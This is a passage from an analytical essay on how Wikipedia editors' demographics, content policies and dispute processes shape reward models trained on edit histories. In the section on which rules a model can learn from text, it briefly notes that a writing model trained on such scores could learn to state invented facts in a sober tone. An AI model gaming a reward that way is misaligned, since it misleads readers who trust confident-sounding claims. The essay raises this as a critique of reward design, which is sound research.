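A survey can help us estimate how many editors belong to each group, but the makeup of the training data also depends on how many edits each person makes, which varies enormously. On the English edition, 775,435 registered editors made at least one edit in 2024, according to Wikipedia's page about its contributors. About half of them were new accounts, often making their only edit. In a typical month, around 300,000 registered accounts edit, and a little over 5,000 of them make 100 edits or more.

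Those 5,000 people are fewer than 2% of the month's registered editors. Each makes at least 100 edits, so together they make at least 500,000. That is about a tenth of the edits to the English edition, which receives about two per second, or more than 5 million a month. Their real share is probably much larger, because 100 edits is only the minimum for being counted in the group.

Researchers have measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has made the same number of edits and approaches 1 when one person has made nearly all of them. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (2016) found that, across Wikimedia projects, the coefficient rises with a project's total number of edits. *Intellectual interchanges in the history of the massive online open-editing encyclopedia, Wikipedia* (2015) found inequality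 within individual articles too. It was greatest in articles with few editors for their number of edits, or many edits for their number of readers, and article length made little difference. A builder who samples pairs evenly from all edits will take many from articles that a handful of people look after.

Recent figures suggest that the work is becoming more concentrated. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2026) reported that Wikipedia was gaining 36% fewer new contributors while total edits had risen. In the 2018 survey, half of contributors agreed that if they stopped, their work would not get done in a reasonable time, and the most active were the most likely to agree.

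Suppose that women are 14% of editors and that everyone else makes twice as many edits on average. The women's decision weight is then

0.14 × 1 / (0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 2) = 0.075,

so a group that makes up 14% of editors makes 7.5% of the decisions. The factor of two is not arbitrary. It was the gap between the average man and the average woman in figures from 2009, when women were also only 6% of the editors with more than 500 edits. Whether it is still that large is another matter.

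A newer study suggests that it may have shrunk, at least on some pages. For *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, Baker and Al Sawadi (2026) chose 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, and 20 Arabic ones. They recorded what the most active editors of these articles had made public about themselves. In 14.2% of 800 observations, the editor publicly identified as a woman. Each observation is one editor on one article, so someone active on several articles can count several times. This makes the figure closer to a decision weight than a headcount would be, and it is almost the same as the survey's 14%. But some editors keep their gender private, which complicates the comparison, and 100 chosen articles are a tiny part of Wikipedia.

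In 2018, highly active editors were on average slightly older and slightly better educated than less active ones. Weighting editors by how many decisions they make would therefore shift the profile a little further towards older graduates.

An editor's weight in the training data also depends on how the data is selected. Askell and colleagues trained their reward model on reverted vandalism, so an editor's weight depends on how often they revert vandalism rather than how many edits they make. A patroller who spends the evenings clicking "rollback" has a great deal of weight in that dataset, while someone who writes one careful article a month has almost none. The Foundation's surveys group editors by number of edits, so they provide little information about who does the reverting.

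### Where editors live, and which places they write about

Most evidence about location suggests that editors are concentrated in the same few regions. In the 2018 survey, 81.1% of respondents were from the Global North. In the articles that Baker and Al Sawadi studied, 67.9% of observations with location data were of editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. The two percentages cover different groups of countries and different kinds of editor, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the share of editors from elsewhere has grown.

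Wikipedians tend to write about places near them, so regions with few editors are described by outsiders or not at all. In 2009 Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that Antarctica had more articles than all but one of Africa's 53 countries. Recruiting local editors doesn't fully solve this. Researchers at the same institute reported in 2015 that contributors in low-income countries wrote more about high-income countries than about their own.

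A preference pair used to train a reward model may therefore record the judgement of someone who is editing an article about a town in Kenya and has never been there. That editor may be perfectly able to correct a spelling mistake, but is less reliable on which of the town's politicians deserves a paragraph.

Language makes the imbalance worse. The Signpost reports about 160,000 articles in Hindi for 600 million speakers, 150,000 in Bengali for 230 million, and 80,000 in Swahili for 100 million, while the English edition has about 7 million articles. If a reward model's training data samples each edition in proportion to its number of edits, it will include very few from these three, and their editors may not be typical of the speakers of those languages.

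In a small edition, one enthusiast can produce a large part of the data. Graham noticed in 2011 that Swahili Wikipedia had a surprising number of articles about places in Turkey. They came from dedicated editors who had been creating large numbers of very short articles about subjects they liked, and did not reflect a general interest in Turkey among Swahili speakers.

### Bots, patrollers and administrators

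Some of the most active accounts on Wikipedia are bots. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) mentions "a substantial number of bots" but does not give their share of edits. Reward model builders can measure that share in their own datasets because Wikipedia marks approved bot accounts. Schick and colleagues removed bot edits. If a builder keeps them, they are best treated as the decisions of whoever wrote the bot, repeated thousands of times. For most of Wikipedia's history, according to the same report, editors knew who that was, but AI systems that can edit on their own are now making this harder to ensure.

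Administrators are editors whom the community trusts to block accounts and protect or delete pages. Their decisions can determine who is able to edit an article, so their demographics matter more than their numbers suggest, but little information is available. In 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation used interviews, surveys and activity logs to study why people become administrators and why they leave, but its summary gives no breakdown by gender, age or country. The Foundation also surveyed 83 editors in four language editions about how they divide their time between patrolling and other editing. The survey helps explain the work, but its sample is far too small to describe patrollers worldwide.

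The general survey figures are a poor substitute for data on administrators. Administrators have usually edited for a long time, and in the 2009 figures women were a smaller share of heavy editors than of all editors. Men are therefore probably an even larger majority of administrators, but this is a guess from old data about a different group.

### Accounts that say nothing

Most accounts don't disclose the editor's gender or country. Editors usually work under pseudonyms, and those who describe themselves on their profiles may not be typical. Someone building a reward model therefore can't look up the gender and country of the editor behind each revert and add up how much weight each group has in the decisions.

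Public profiles reveal little about what share of editors are women. Suppose that 30% of the accounts in a dataset state a gender and that 14% of those are women. The true share could be anywhere from about 4% (0.3 × 0.14), if none of the other accounts belong to women, to about 74%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, but any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about people who chose not to state their gender. Some of these people answer confidential surveys, but the published results don't link their answers to their edits.

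Even a complete list of editors' ages, genders and countries would not show what they value. Two retired engineers in Hamburg can disagree about every article on nuclear power. Discussing Wikipedia's neutrality rule in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) write that individual editors and edits can look biased while their combined effect is a balanced article. On a contentious page, that balance may depend on people with opposing views correcting each other for years. A reward model trained on single edits gets each correction without the rest of the exchange.

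## What do Wikipedia's rules ask editors to prefer?

Surveys reveal little about what Wikipedia's editors value, but editors have written down the standards they apply to each other's work. The English edition has three core content policies: neutral point of view (NPOV), verifiability and no original research. It has stricter rules for content about living people and medicine. Other language editions have their own versions. An editor who follows these rules will often prefer one sentence to another for reasons unrelated to personal taste, and sometimes for reasons that a reader can't see in the sentence itself.

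### Tone and due weight

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires editors to represent all the significant views in reliable sources fairly and proportionately, without adding their own. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work at the Wikimedia Foundation, split the policy into tone and due weight.

The rules on tone ask editors not to praise or disparage a subject in Wikipedia's own voice, and to attribute opinions to the people who hold them. In the Ilse Varga article, an editor might replace "Varga's breathtaking Harbour Library finally gave the city a building to be proud of" with "Varga designed the Harbour Library, which opened in 2018". If a well-known critic called the building breathtaking, the article can quote the critic. Editors also shouldn't present established facts as opinions, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", an example from Johnson and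 colleagues.

Due weight concerns how much space each view gets. If 18 of the 20 published reviews of the library were favourable, an editor should replace "Critics were divided over the library" with "Most critics praised the library, though two disliked its bare concrete interior". Both sentences are calm and polite, and the second is better only because it represents the reviews more accurately.

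Under NPOV, editors therefore weigh a view by how common it is in reliable sources, not by its popularity among the public or editors, so opposing opinions don't automatically get equal space. Even if 60% of the city's residents hate the library, its critical reception is still mostly favourable. The residents' opposition gets space once a newspaper or a historian reports it. Where experts agree on a scientific question, editors reject equal treatment of other views. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't mention modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article.

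Johnson and colleagues describe the goal as an impartial summary, which need not produce impartial content. If the reliable sources on a subject are mostly hostile to it, an accurate summary of them will be hostile too. Editors consider a source biased if it represents a particular viewpoint and unreliable if it misrepresents facts, so a newspaper with strong political opinions can still count as reliable.

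The values of the press and academia therefore enter Wikipedia through its sources, and would do so even if every editor followed the rules perfectly. For example, no newspaper had reported the quarrel at Varga's firm, so B had nothing to cite.

### Rules about evidence

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim, even if the editor adding it is sure it is true. A librarian might write, from experience, "The roof has leaked every winter since the library opened". Another editor could replace that with "The library closed for roof repairs in 2021", citing a newspaper. The first sentence may be true, and more useful to someone planning a visit, but readers cannot check it.

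Editors can leave out a detail that has a published source if they agree it adds nothing to the article. Wikipedia requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims, including claims that contradict the prevailing view in a field. This makes it harder to add false theories, and also correct ones that most experts have not yet accepted.

Wikipedia's no original research policy bans conclusions that no reliable source has drawn, even if each fact behind them is well sourced. An editor would replace "The library went 40% over budget in 2018, which led Varga to leave her firm" with "Varga left her firm in 2019", and mention the budget elsewhere. Putting two facts side by side can also break the rule. One of the policy's examples says that the United Nations aims to keep the peace but that there have been 160 wars since it was founded, which implies that it has failed. Adding "only"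 before "160" would imply that it has succeeded.

For living people, editors also have to consider privacy and possible harm. If an article says "Varga grew up in Graz with her brother Tomas, whom police arrested for fraud in 2021", an editor would probably cut this to "Varga grew up in Graz with a brother", even if a local newspaper reported the arrest. Both versions may be accurate, and preferring the shorter one is a moral judgement about her brother's interests. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons discourages reporting accusations against people who aren't public figures unless a court has convicted them. Public figures get less protection, so if several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair, the article should include it, but only as an allegation and with any denial.

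Medical claims need stronger sources than most other claims. Wikipedia's guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* requires biomedical information to come from independent secondary sources, which analyse other people's research. Wiki Education's *poor medical sources*, a training page for new editors, advises against using nearly all medical journal papers other than reviews, even those by top researchers in top journals. So an editor might replace "A 2025 trial showed that marrowleaf tea lowers blood pressure" (the herb is invented) with "There is too little evidence to say whether marrowleaf tea lowers blood pressure", citing a review. Editors accept that some correct findings will be added late so that Wikipedia is wrong less often.

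### Which rules can a model learn from text alone?

A reward model that receives only the two passages can learn most about the rules on tone, because the words that break them are in the passage. Whether a passage follows the other rules usually depends on facts outside it, such as the 20 reviews of the library. Citations would help a model somewhat, but Askell and colleagues removed them from their training data, as model builders commonly do.

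Even with the citations kept, a model would have to learn more than the names of sources, because editors judge a source partly by its context. According to Johnson and colleagues, editors of the English edition consider the technology site CNET generally reliable only for articles from before October 2020. They accept Forbes when a staff member wrote the article, and HuffPost on subjects other than politics.

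On the other hand, developers usually build reward models from language models trained on large amounts of published text. Such a model may well detect that an article gives a famous fringe theory too much space. It is much less likely to have learned what 20 critics thought of a provincial library, or what a newspaper reported last month. An edit-derived reward will therefore probably reflect due weight better on famous subjects than on obscure ones.

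The reward model could also learn what well-sourced writing looks like without learning to check anything. "The library closed for roof repairs in 2021" has a date, a specific event and no emotional adjectives, and it would look just as good if someone had made it up. A writing model trained on its scores could learn to state invented facts in a sober tone.

Judging even the tone of a sentence sometimes requires facts from outside it. Johnson and colleagues point out that the word "dictator" may be biased in one article and an accurate reflection of the sources in another. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by narrowing the task. It gives a language model a sentence and excerpts from the NPOV policy, and tells it to skip any guidance that requires outside facts, sources or viewpoints. This is sensible for a tool that edits single sentences, but it leaves out most of the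 policy on due weight.

### What neutrality edits teach

The standard collection of edits about tone is the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, on which Schick and colleagues tested PEER. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues built it for *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). They collected 423,823 edits made to English Wikipedia between 2004 and 2019 whose editors had given a reason related to NPOV. They then discarded edits that changed more than one sentence, replaced more than half of the words, or added references or links, which left about 180,000 sentence pairs. These filters make the corpus cleaner, but they remove most edits about due weight, because an editor who gives a neglected view more space will usually add a source or several sentences.

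The researchers labelled 500 of the pairs by hand. Framing, the use of words linked to a point of view, accounted for 57.7%. For example, one editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a video game. Another 25% involved words that make a claim seem more or less believable. In a sentence about a world conspiracy, an editor changed "revealing" to "alleging". In 11.7%, the original sentence contained an assumption about a group, such as that all programmers are men. The rest were noise.

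Some of these edits involve values as well as plain language. In a sentence about marriage, an editor replaced "holy union" with "personal union". Calling marriage holy in Wikipedia's own voice breaks the rule, but a religious reader could reasonably doubt that "personal" is neutral. A reward model trained on the pair would learn to score the secular wording higher.

Experienced editors made most of the neutrality edits. People with less than a month on Wikipedia made 15% of them, compared with 34% of edits in a random sample.

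In *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) came closer to building a reward model for neutrality, although they designed it to measure bias, not to train another model. They collected 895,957 pairs of article versions from before and after neutrality edits, kept only the plain text, and trained a program to predict which version was more biased. Like a Bradley-Terry model, the program gives each text a score. It represents an article by adding up a list of numbers for each word and rescaling the total. This lets the researchers work out which words push the score towards bias. In the simplest version, a word's numbers are the same wherever it appears, so word order makes no difference.

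Suresh and colleagues also checked 100 neutrality edits themselves and agreed that 82 had reduced bias. None of the other 18 seemed to do significant harm, but they thought these edits had not necessarily reduced bias, so the labels on them may not mark an improvement.

Their choice to compare texts is well founded. They cite an earlier model for detecting promotional writing that was right 64.3% of the time when it labelled one text at a time, but 74.1% when it ranked texts. An article on a controversial political topic may always contain more opinion than one about chemistry, and comparing two versions of the same article avoids having to set an acceptable level of opinion.

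In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether three general-purpose language models, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, could detect bias in single passages from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Half the passages were from before a neutrality edit and half from after. Accuracy with the best prompt was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Including Wikipedia's NPOV guidelines in the prompt made no significant difference. When the prompt contained no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium more often mistook biased passages for neutral ones.

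The models tended to react to single loaded words. They flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the insult came from the advertisement, not the editor. Much stronger models exist now, so 64% is a poor guide to what is currently possible. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers identified the word an editor had considered biased only 37% of the time.

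GPT-4 did better at rewriting biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones editors had also cut. Editors mostly cut words, while GPT-4 added more than it cut. When 147 crowdworkers in the United States compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors', without being told which was which, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time.

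If a company trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' choices, the model would favour GPT-4's longer rewrites, whereas a model trained on the edits would learn from the editors' smaller cuts. The crowdworkers may have been responding partly to GPT-4's grammar fixes, but the editors' versions weren't always more neutral. One editor changed a statement that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats". A GPT-4 version said that the clinic "claims to treat" them, which the researchers thought was arguably closer to the neutrality rule.

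Developers still use the corpus. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated journalism, uses a model trained on it to rewrite biased sentences, and so applies Wikipedia editors' idea of a neutral tone to news. That model scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to the reference rewrites. In Pryzant and colleagues' tests, however, copying the biased sentence unchanged scored 0.91 on the same measure, because neutrality edits change few words. The test sets differ, but a high similarity score isn't enough to show that a model has learned neutrality.

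### Is English Wikipedia politically slanted?

Researchers disagree about whether these rules lead to politically neutral articles. In 2012, the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans typically use. They found that articles on US politics leaned Democratic in Wikipedia's early years and that the lean shrank over its first decade. According to Johnson and colleagues, it shrank particularly because editors created new articles and filled gaps. They also note that 60% of the articles on US politics contained none of the phrases, so the method could not measure their slant.

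Preference pairs record changes within articles, so if much of the improvement came from new articles, a reward model trained on revisions would learn little about it.

More recent work has also found a lean to the left. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, David Rozado found that Wikipedia tends to mention right-leaning public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-leaning ones. Johnson and colleagues advise against most uses of sentiment analysis because it doesn't usually distinguish a neutral account of something bad from a loaded account of something neutral. For example, an article about a politician imprisoned for fraud will be negative under any fair rule. This is a good reason not to treat the sentiment gap as a measure of bias, but the gap could still be harmful.

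There is better evidence that disagreement among editors helps. Johnson and colleagues describe research in which heavily edited articles became more moderate, as slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views and the most biased contributors left. Another study surveyed editors about their politics and found that politically mixed groups had more constructive debates and wrote higher-quality articles, including on social and scientific subjects. But only 118 of the 500 editors who were contacted replied, and mixed groups may gather around articles that would have been good anyway.

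Heather Ford, a media scholar, questions whether Wikipedia's process is as neutral as its reputation suggests. In her 2022 book *Writing the Revolution*, she follows the English article on the 2011 Egyptian revolution over a decade and argues that its facts emerged from struggles over who got to write the history. Companies such as Google then spread those facts widely, which makes them look more impartial. If she is right, counting partisan phrases in the finished article would miss the accounts that editors rejected.

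Johnson and colleagues argue that the results of research on Wikipedia's bias depend on what researchers compare it with. No neutral body of knowledge exists to serve as the standard. When researchers compared Wikipedia's coverage of US politics with Encyclopaedia Britannica's, for example, the differences came from Wikipedia's longer articles and wider range of topics more than from its tone. Researchers can instead study the sources Wikipedia cites, but one study of 29 million citations could match only 16.6% of them to a rating of political leaning.

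They are right about the baseline, but that is a reason to be uncertain about slant, not to assume there is none. The Wikimedia Foundation also has an interest in the outcome, and under the guidance, researchers should consider whether their communications will make Wikipedia weaker or stronger.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's language model. Koch and Posztos ran a classifier on each sentence and defined an article's lean as the average probability that the sentence's writer supports conservatives, minus the same average for liberals. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Whether a reader concludes that Wikipedia is unfair to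 Republicans or that Grokipedia flatters them depends on which encyclopedia the reader takes as neutral.

Koch and Posztos also compared the lean of 1,022 biographies with the politicians' voting records in Congress. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography sounded, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437, against 0.210 on Wikipedia). Because the classifier can't separate describing a conservative position from supporting it, even a perfectly neutral set of biographies would probably have some slope, so Wikipedia's slope isn't a measure of its bias.

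Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had several language models rate neutrality using a definition based on NPOV. Because this definition might favour Wikipedia, they also tested a different prompt. The change left 86% of the ratings exactly the same and switched about 4% between positive and negative, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain their results. But most commercial language models were trained on Wikipedia, so they may apply Wikipedia's idea of neutrality even without being given a definition.

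### What people want from an assistant

Even a perfect measure of encyclopedic writing would be a poor guide to judging many of the answers people want from an AI assistant. Someone choosing between two job offers may want a recommendation, while NPOV would favour a fair summary of the arguments. What the user says about their manager would fail verifiability because nobody has published it. Combining facts from several sources to reach a new conclusion would count as original research, although users often ask an assistant to do this. A patient with few options may want to hear about last month's trial, with suitable warnings, before anyone has written a review.

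Wikipedia's ban on original research doesn't apply to talk pages, where editors discuss what an article should contain and often argue for their own conclusions. A dataset built only from article edits leaves out these discussions, so a reward model trained on it learns how editors write for the public but not how they advise each other.

Outside Wikipedia, the score could also count a difference in style as a difference in quality. Johnson and colleagues warn against applying models that detect NPOV violations to other kinds of writing without further testing. Suresh and colleagues tried their model on other texts, and it rated legal texts as the least biased and news as the most biased, with Wikipedia in between. That order is plausible for subjectivity, but an assistant trained to maximise such a score might start to write like a legal text. "You should see a doctor today" could score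 worse than "Medical attention may be appropriate in such cases", even when the person needs to hear the first.

NPOV is more useful for an assistant when the question is about a public controversy. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to writing neutral answers. A developer could use an edit-derived reward for contested political questions and a different one for personal advice, but many questions don't fit clearly into either group. Someone who asks whether a politician lied usually wants a yes or a no, but NPOV allows an answer that direct only if reliable sources agree.

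## Who decides which revisions survive?

Editors who accept the same rules can still disagree about how to apply them. Suppose editor D adds a sentence to the article on Ilse Varga's Harbour Library, "Many residents consider the library a waste of public money", and cites a regional newspaper. Editor E thinks one local report doesn't justify the sentence. On English Wikipedia, the sentence may have to get past software, several volunteers, a public discussion and, in rare cases, a committee. The article's history contains clear evidence of some of these steps but none of others.

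### The first few minutes

When D publishes the edit, Wikipedia's software first checks it against the edit filters, which are rules trusted volunteers write to catch familiar kinds of abuse, such as a new account deleting most of a page. Depending on the filter, the software refuses the edit, shows D a warning, or saves the edit with a tag that helps others find it. A refused edit appears only in a separate log and never becomes a revision, so a dataset built from page histories lacks many of the crudest things people try to add.

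D's sentence gets through, and ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot, scores it next. Volunteers trained the bot on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as constructive. It reverts edits that score above a threshold, often within seconds. Its operators keep the threshold high to limit how often it reverts good edits, although this means it misses a lot of vandalism. It still reverts some good edits, and *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) cites research showing that such bots drive some well-meaning newcomers away.

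The bot's edit summaries begin "Reverting possible vandalism by" and name the editor whose change it reverted. Askell and colleagues searched for summaries like these, so their reward model may have learned partly from the output of the older classifier that the bot uses.

Patrollers handle less certain cases. They use tools such as Huggle, which show a queue of suspicious edits, and decide whether to revert each one and warn its author. They mostly look for vandalism and other obvious problems. A patroller who sees that D has cited a newspaper will probably move on, leaving no record in the article's history that anyone checked.

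### Two editors and a talk page

Editors can put articles on a watchlist, which shows them recent changes. E watches the library article, sees the new sentence the next morning, and reverts it with the summary "Undue weight, one local source". Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, D's sentence had presumed consensus until the revert, and E's version now has it until somebody objects.

The policy advises D to look for a compromise, and to start a discussion on the talk page if that fails too. D tries a more careful sentence, "In 2021, a regional newspaper reported complaints about the library's cost", and E reverts that as well. A dataset of reverts now has two pairs, and D's text is the rejected one in both. Neither pair shows that D's second attempt was better than the first.

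D and E then argue on the talk page, which has its own revision history. To limit how often editors override each other, the three-revert rule bars anyone from making more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours, except to undo obvious vandalism or serious violations of the policy on living people. An administrator can block someone who breaks the rule or keeps up a slower edit war.

The limit applies to each person, so the side with more editors can revert more often. If editor F agrees with E, the two of them have six reverts a day between them and D has three. D will have to stop first, even with the better argument. If an administrator blocks D, the block appears in a separate log, and the article's history shows only that D made no more edits.

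### Asking strangers

If two editors disagree, they can ask for a third opinion, which is not binding. Larger groups can get help from a moderator on the dispute resolution noticeboard or ask for advice on a noticeboard for a particular policy. Most noticeboard threads are routine. The Signpost's *What is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes a power law in which a few threads grow into very long arguments and most stay short.

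A request for comment brings in more people. An editor posts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, and Wikipedia lists it where uninvolved editors can find it. The discussion usually lasts about a month. The editors who respond are not a representative sample. On Wikipedia's "Discussions for discussion" page, one editor wrote in December 2023 that consensus relies on "a small, self-selected sampling of editors" who happen to notice a discussion.

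When the outcome of a discussion is obvious, the participants can act on it. Otherwise they can ask an experienced editor who took no part to close the discussion. The closer, who is often but not always an administrator, reads the comments and records the consensus in a note. Under the consensus policy, the quality of the arguments matters more than the number of people making them, and "I just don't like it" usually doesn't count.

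Suppose 12 people want D's sentence removed and 9 want to keep it. If most of the 12 say only that the library is beautiful, while the 9 have found three more newspaper reports, the closer should side with the 9. This gives the closer considerable power, especially when both sides cite rules. Wikipedia's essay "Wisdom of the crowd" defends giving some weight to numbers. It argues that once a discussion has become repetitive, a large majority is evidence of a stronger argument, because strong arguments persuade more people, though this works only if people arrive willing to change their minds.

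Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder and one of its best-known critics, wants to abolish decision-making by consensus. In *End decision-making by "consensus"*, he calls consensus "an institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent behind apparent unanimity. He overstates this, since the policy is open about not requiring unanimity. But his complaint fits edit-derived training data very well, because a preference pair doesn't show how many people disagreed. Twenty-one people have argued for a month, but after the closer's note, someone changes the article and the history gains one revision. That revision produces a single preference pair, as many as ClueBot NG can produce in a few seconds.

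When a discussion ends without consensus, the article usually stays as it was before the disputed change. D's sentence was the change, so it would stay out. If the article had included the sentence for years and E had wanted to remove it, the same discussion would have left it in. The default is different for contentious claims about living people, so editors would often remove one about Varga herself, whether it was old or new. In each case, the dataset may gain a definite label from a discussion that neither side won.

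### Protection and sanctions

If an edit war continues, an administrator can protect the page, which limits who may edit it. Under full protection, only administrators can edit. *Page Protection* (Ajmani, 2023) calls this tool "the blunt instrument of Wikipedia". In a dispute about content, administrators normally protect whichever version they find, unless it contains something like vandalism or libel. Editors joke that it is always the wrong version. Protection adds an entry to the page history without changing the text, and the reverts stop. If a reward model's builder judges text by how long it lasts, the protected version gets credit for days when its opponents could not edit it.

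Sanctions are the last step in a dispute. Administrators can block accounts and decide whether an edit breaks a policy, but they do not rule on whether D or E is right about the library. According to Wikipedia's banning policy, the community, the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation can ban people from editing, as can administrators in certain subject areas. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors, takes disputes that others have failed to resolve. It judges behaviour and leaves the content to others. No body makes final rulings on what an article should say, although banning everyone on one side can settle the matter in practice.

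In June 2026, editors banned Sanger. According to the closing note, which 404 Media quotes, they generally agreed that he had canvassed outside Wikipedia by recruiting people to influence its discussions. Editors may revert anything a banned person adds in violation of the ban without giving a further reason. The resulting preference pairs reflect who wrote the text, even when the text is good.

In Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), the researcher Ryan McGrady writes that English Wikipedia has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, and not all of them are active. The site has over 7 million articles, or nearly 9,000 per administrator. McGrady studied two decades of blocks for *The block log* (2025) and found changes that seem to put article quality first while making it harder to recruit and keep volunteers.

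*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) analysed logs from 284 language editions and found that the number of administrators had been stable or growing since 2018 in more than half of them, but had fallen in about two-thirds of the highly active ones. English Wikipedia now chooses administrators through elections as well as its older public process. The Signpost (2025) reported that the older process drew only five candidates in the first half of that year, three of whom succeeded. The July election had 18 candidates.

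### What survival meant in articles about the war in Ukraine

A sentence can survive because editors agree on it, its opponents are exhausted, an administrator has protected the page, or nobody has checked it. All four happened in English Wikipedia's coverage of the Russia-Ukraine war. For *Wikipedia in Wartime*, Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024) interviewed 13 experienced editors of these articles, including three administrators.

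Some of the text that survived did reflect gradual agreement. In the first months, supporters of Ukraine added an update whenever Russia lost a tank or captured a village. Editors moved the daily news into separate timelines, and one editor said in an interview that, with time, "all of that emotion gets whittled out". Reward model builders hope preference pairs will capture something close to this repeated editing by people who have read the article.

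In another case, some editors gave Vladimir Putin his title of president but referred to the Ukrainian president only as "Zelenskyy", arguing that the word "president" needed to appear just once. Wikipedians call this tactic wiki-lawyering, which means applying the rules selectively to get the result one wants. An editor who spent days trying to get equal treatment for the two men told the researchers, "I gave up eventually."

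Editors on both sides of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine used Wikipedia's rules to justify partisan edits. An administrator described how an editor sympathetic to Ukraine had kept Russia's claimed annexation of Donetsk out of the most prominent parts of the city's article by citing the sourcing policy and a style guideline about overloaded opening sentences. A revert in such a dispute may be partisan even if its edit summary gives a valid reason.

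After the main article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine appeared on 24 February 2022, someone changed "Invasion" to "Liberation" in its summary box. Within 12 hours, only "extended confirmed" editors, those with accounts more than 30 days old and over 500 edits, could change the page. In October, the community applied the same restriction to every article about the war. It also barred editors without this status from creating such articles or joining requests for comment about them, though they could still suggest edits on talk pages. Only four other subject areas had protection this broad.

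Kurek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reverts of war-related articles rose in the first week of the invasion and returned to normal within two weeks. That study's researchers suggested that tighter restrictions and growing consensus may have caused the decline. A reward model cannot distinguish these causes from the edits, because reverts fall in both cases. The restrictions were much better at stopping newcomers than at stopping experienced partisans, who could still edit the protected articles and knew which policies to cite.

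Many articles had nobody guarding them. One administrator estimated that dozens were on many people's watchlists, while hundreds of thousands in the wider subject area were on nobody's. How much survival tells us therefore depends on how likely someone is to notice a bad edit. If a is the share of new sentences that informed editors would accept, c is the chance that someone catches an unacceptable one, and nobody removes the acceptable ones, then

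P(acceptable | survived) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − c)).

If half of new sentences are acceptable and editors catch 90% of the bad ones on a closely watched page, a surviving sentence there has a 91% chance of being acceptable. On a neglected page where they catch 10%, the chance is 53%, barely above the original 50%. The numbers in this example are invented. But English Wikipedia has only about 40,000 regular contributors, or one for every 175 articles, so neglected pages must be common. A builder who gives all surviving text the same label ignores the difference between closely watched and neglected pages.

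Six editors thought Wikipedia had coped decently, three were lukewarm, three were mostly negative, and one administrator had no overall opinion. Kurek and colleagues chose people whose contributions to the talk page they considered constructive, then asked them to recommend others. People whom these editors blocked might describe the same disputes very differently.

### Who writes the rules?

Anyone can propose a change to a Wikipedia policy, but the most important policies are old. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) mapped 1,976 pages about how English Wikipedia's editors should behave and the 17,235 links between them. They ranked the pages by eigenvector centrality, which is roughly the chance that a reader would be on a given page if they kept following links at random, but jumped to a random page in the network 15% of the time.

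The page on neutral point of view ranked first by centrality, and the page on verifiability ranked second. Eleven of the top 20 pages existed before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% as many active editors as at its peak in 2007. All 20 existed by the end of 2006. The ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.87 between pages' centrality in 2001 and in 2015.

Heaberlin and DeDeo offer several explanations. The early rules may have worked well, or people who disliked them may not have joined. Those who joined and disagreed may have found it easier to reinterpret a famous rule than to replace it, as the wiki-lawyers did in the war articles. They also imagine that the first editors were mostly students with flexible hours, who might write rules that favour people who can answer criticism immediately. If D works night shifts and E doesn't, D could lose the argument about the library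 for that reason alone.

But we can't tell from a page's creation date who wrote its current text. Thousands of edits can change what a policy requires while its name and position in the network stay the same. In the same study, the number of people who had edited a page predicted its centrality far better than its age did. The evidence is strong that early editors chose which principles would dominate, but weaker on how much of today's detailed wording is theirs.

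Wikipedia editors label pages as policies, guidelines or essays using ready-made notices called templates. *Templates and sovereignty* (2026) studied how pages get their authority by examining edits and comments on 15 rules over 15 years, mainly in the English and Spanish editions. It found that an "incredibly small number of editors" used the templates in ways that "determine community consensus, rather than reflect it".

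Fifteen rules are a small sample, and an editor who adds a policy template may be recording what many others already think. But the template still affects later disputes, because the editor who closes a discussion gives arguments based on policy more weight than arguments based on essays. The person who promoted a page to policy in 2005 may have influenced more preference pairs than any patroller, even if their decision weight is zero because they made none of the recorded choices between texts.

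### Rules against AI-written text

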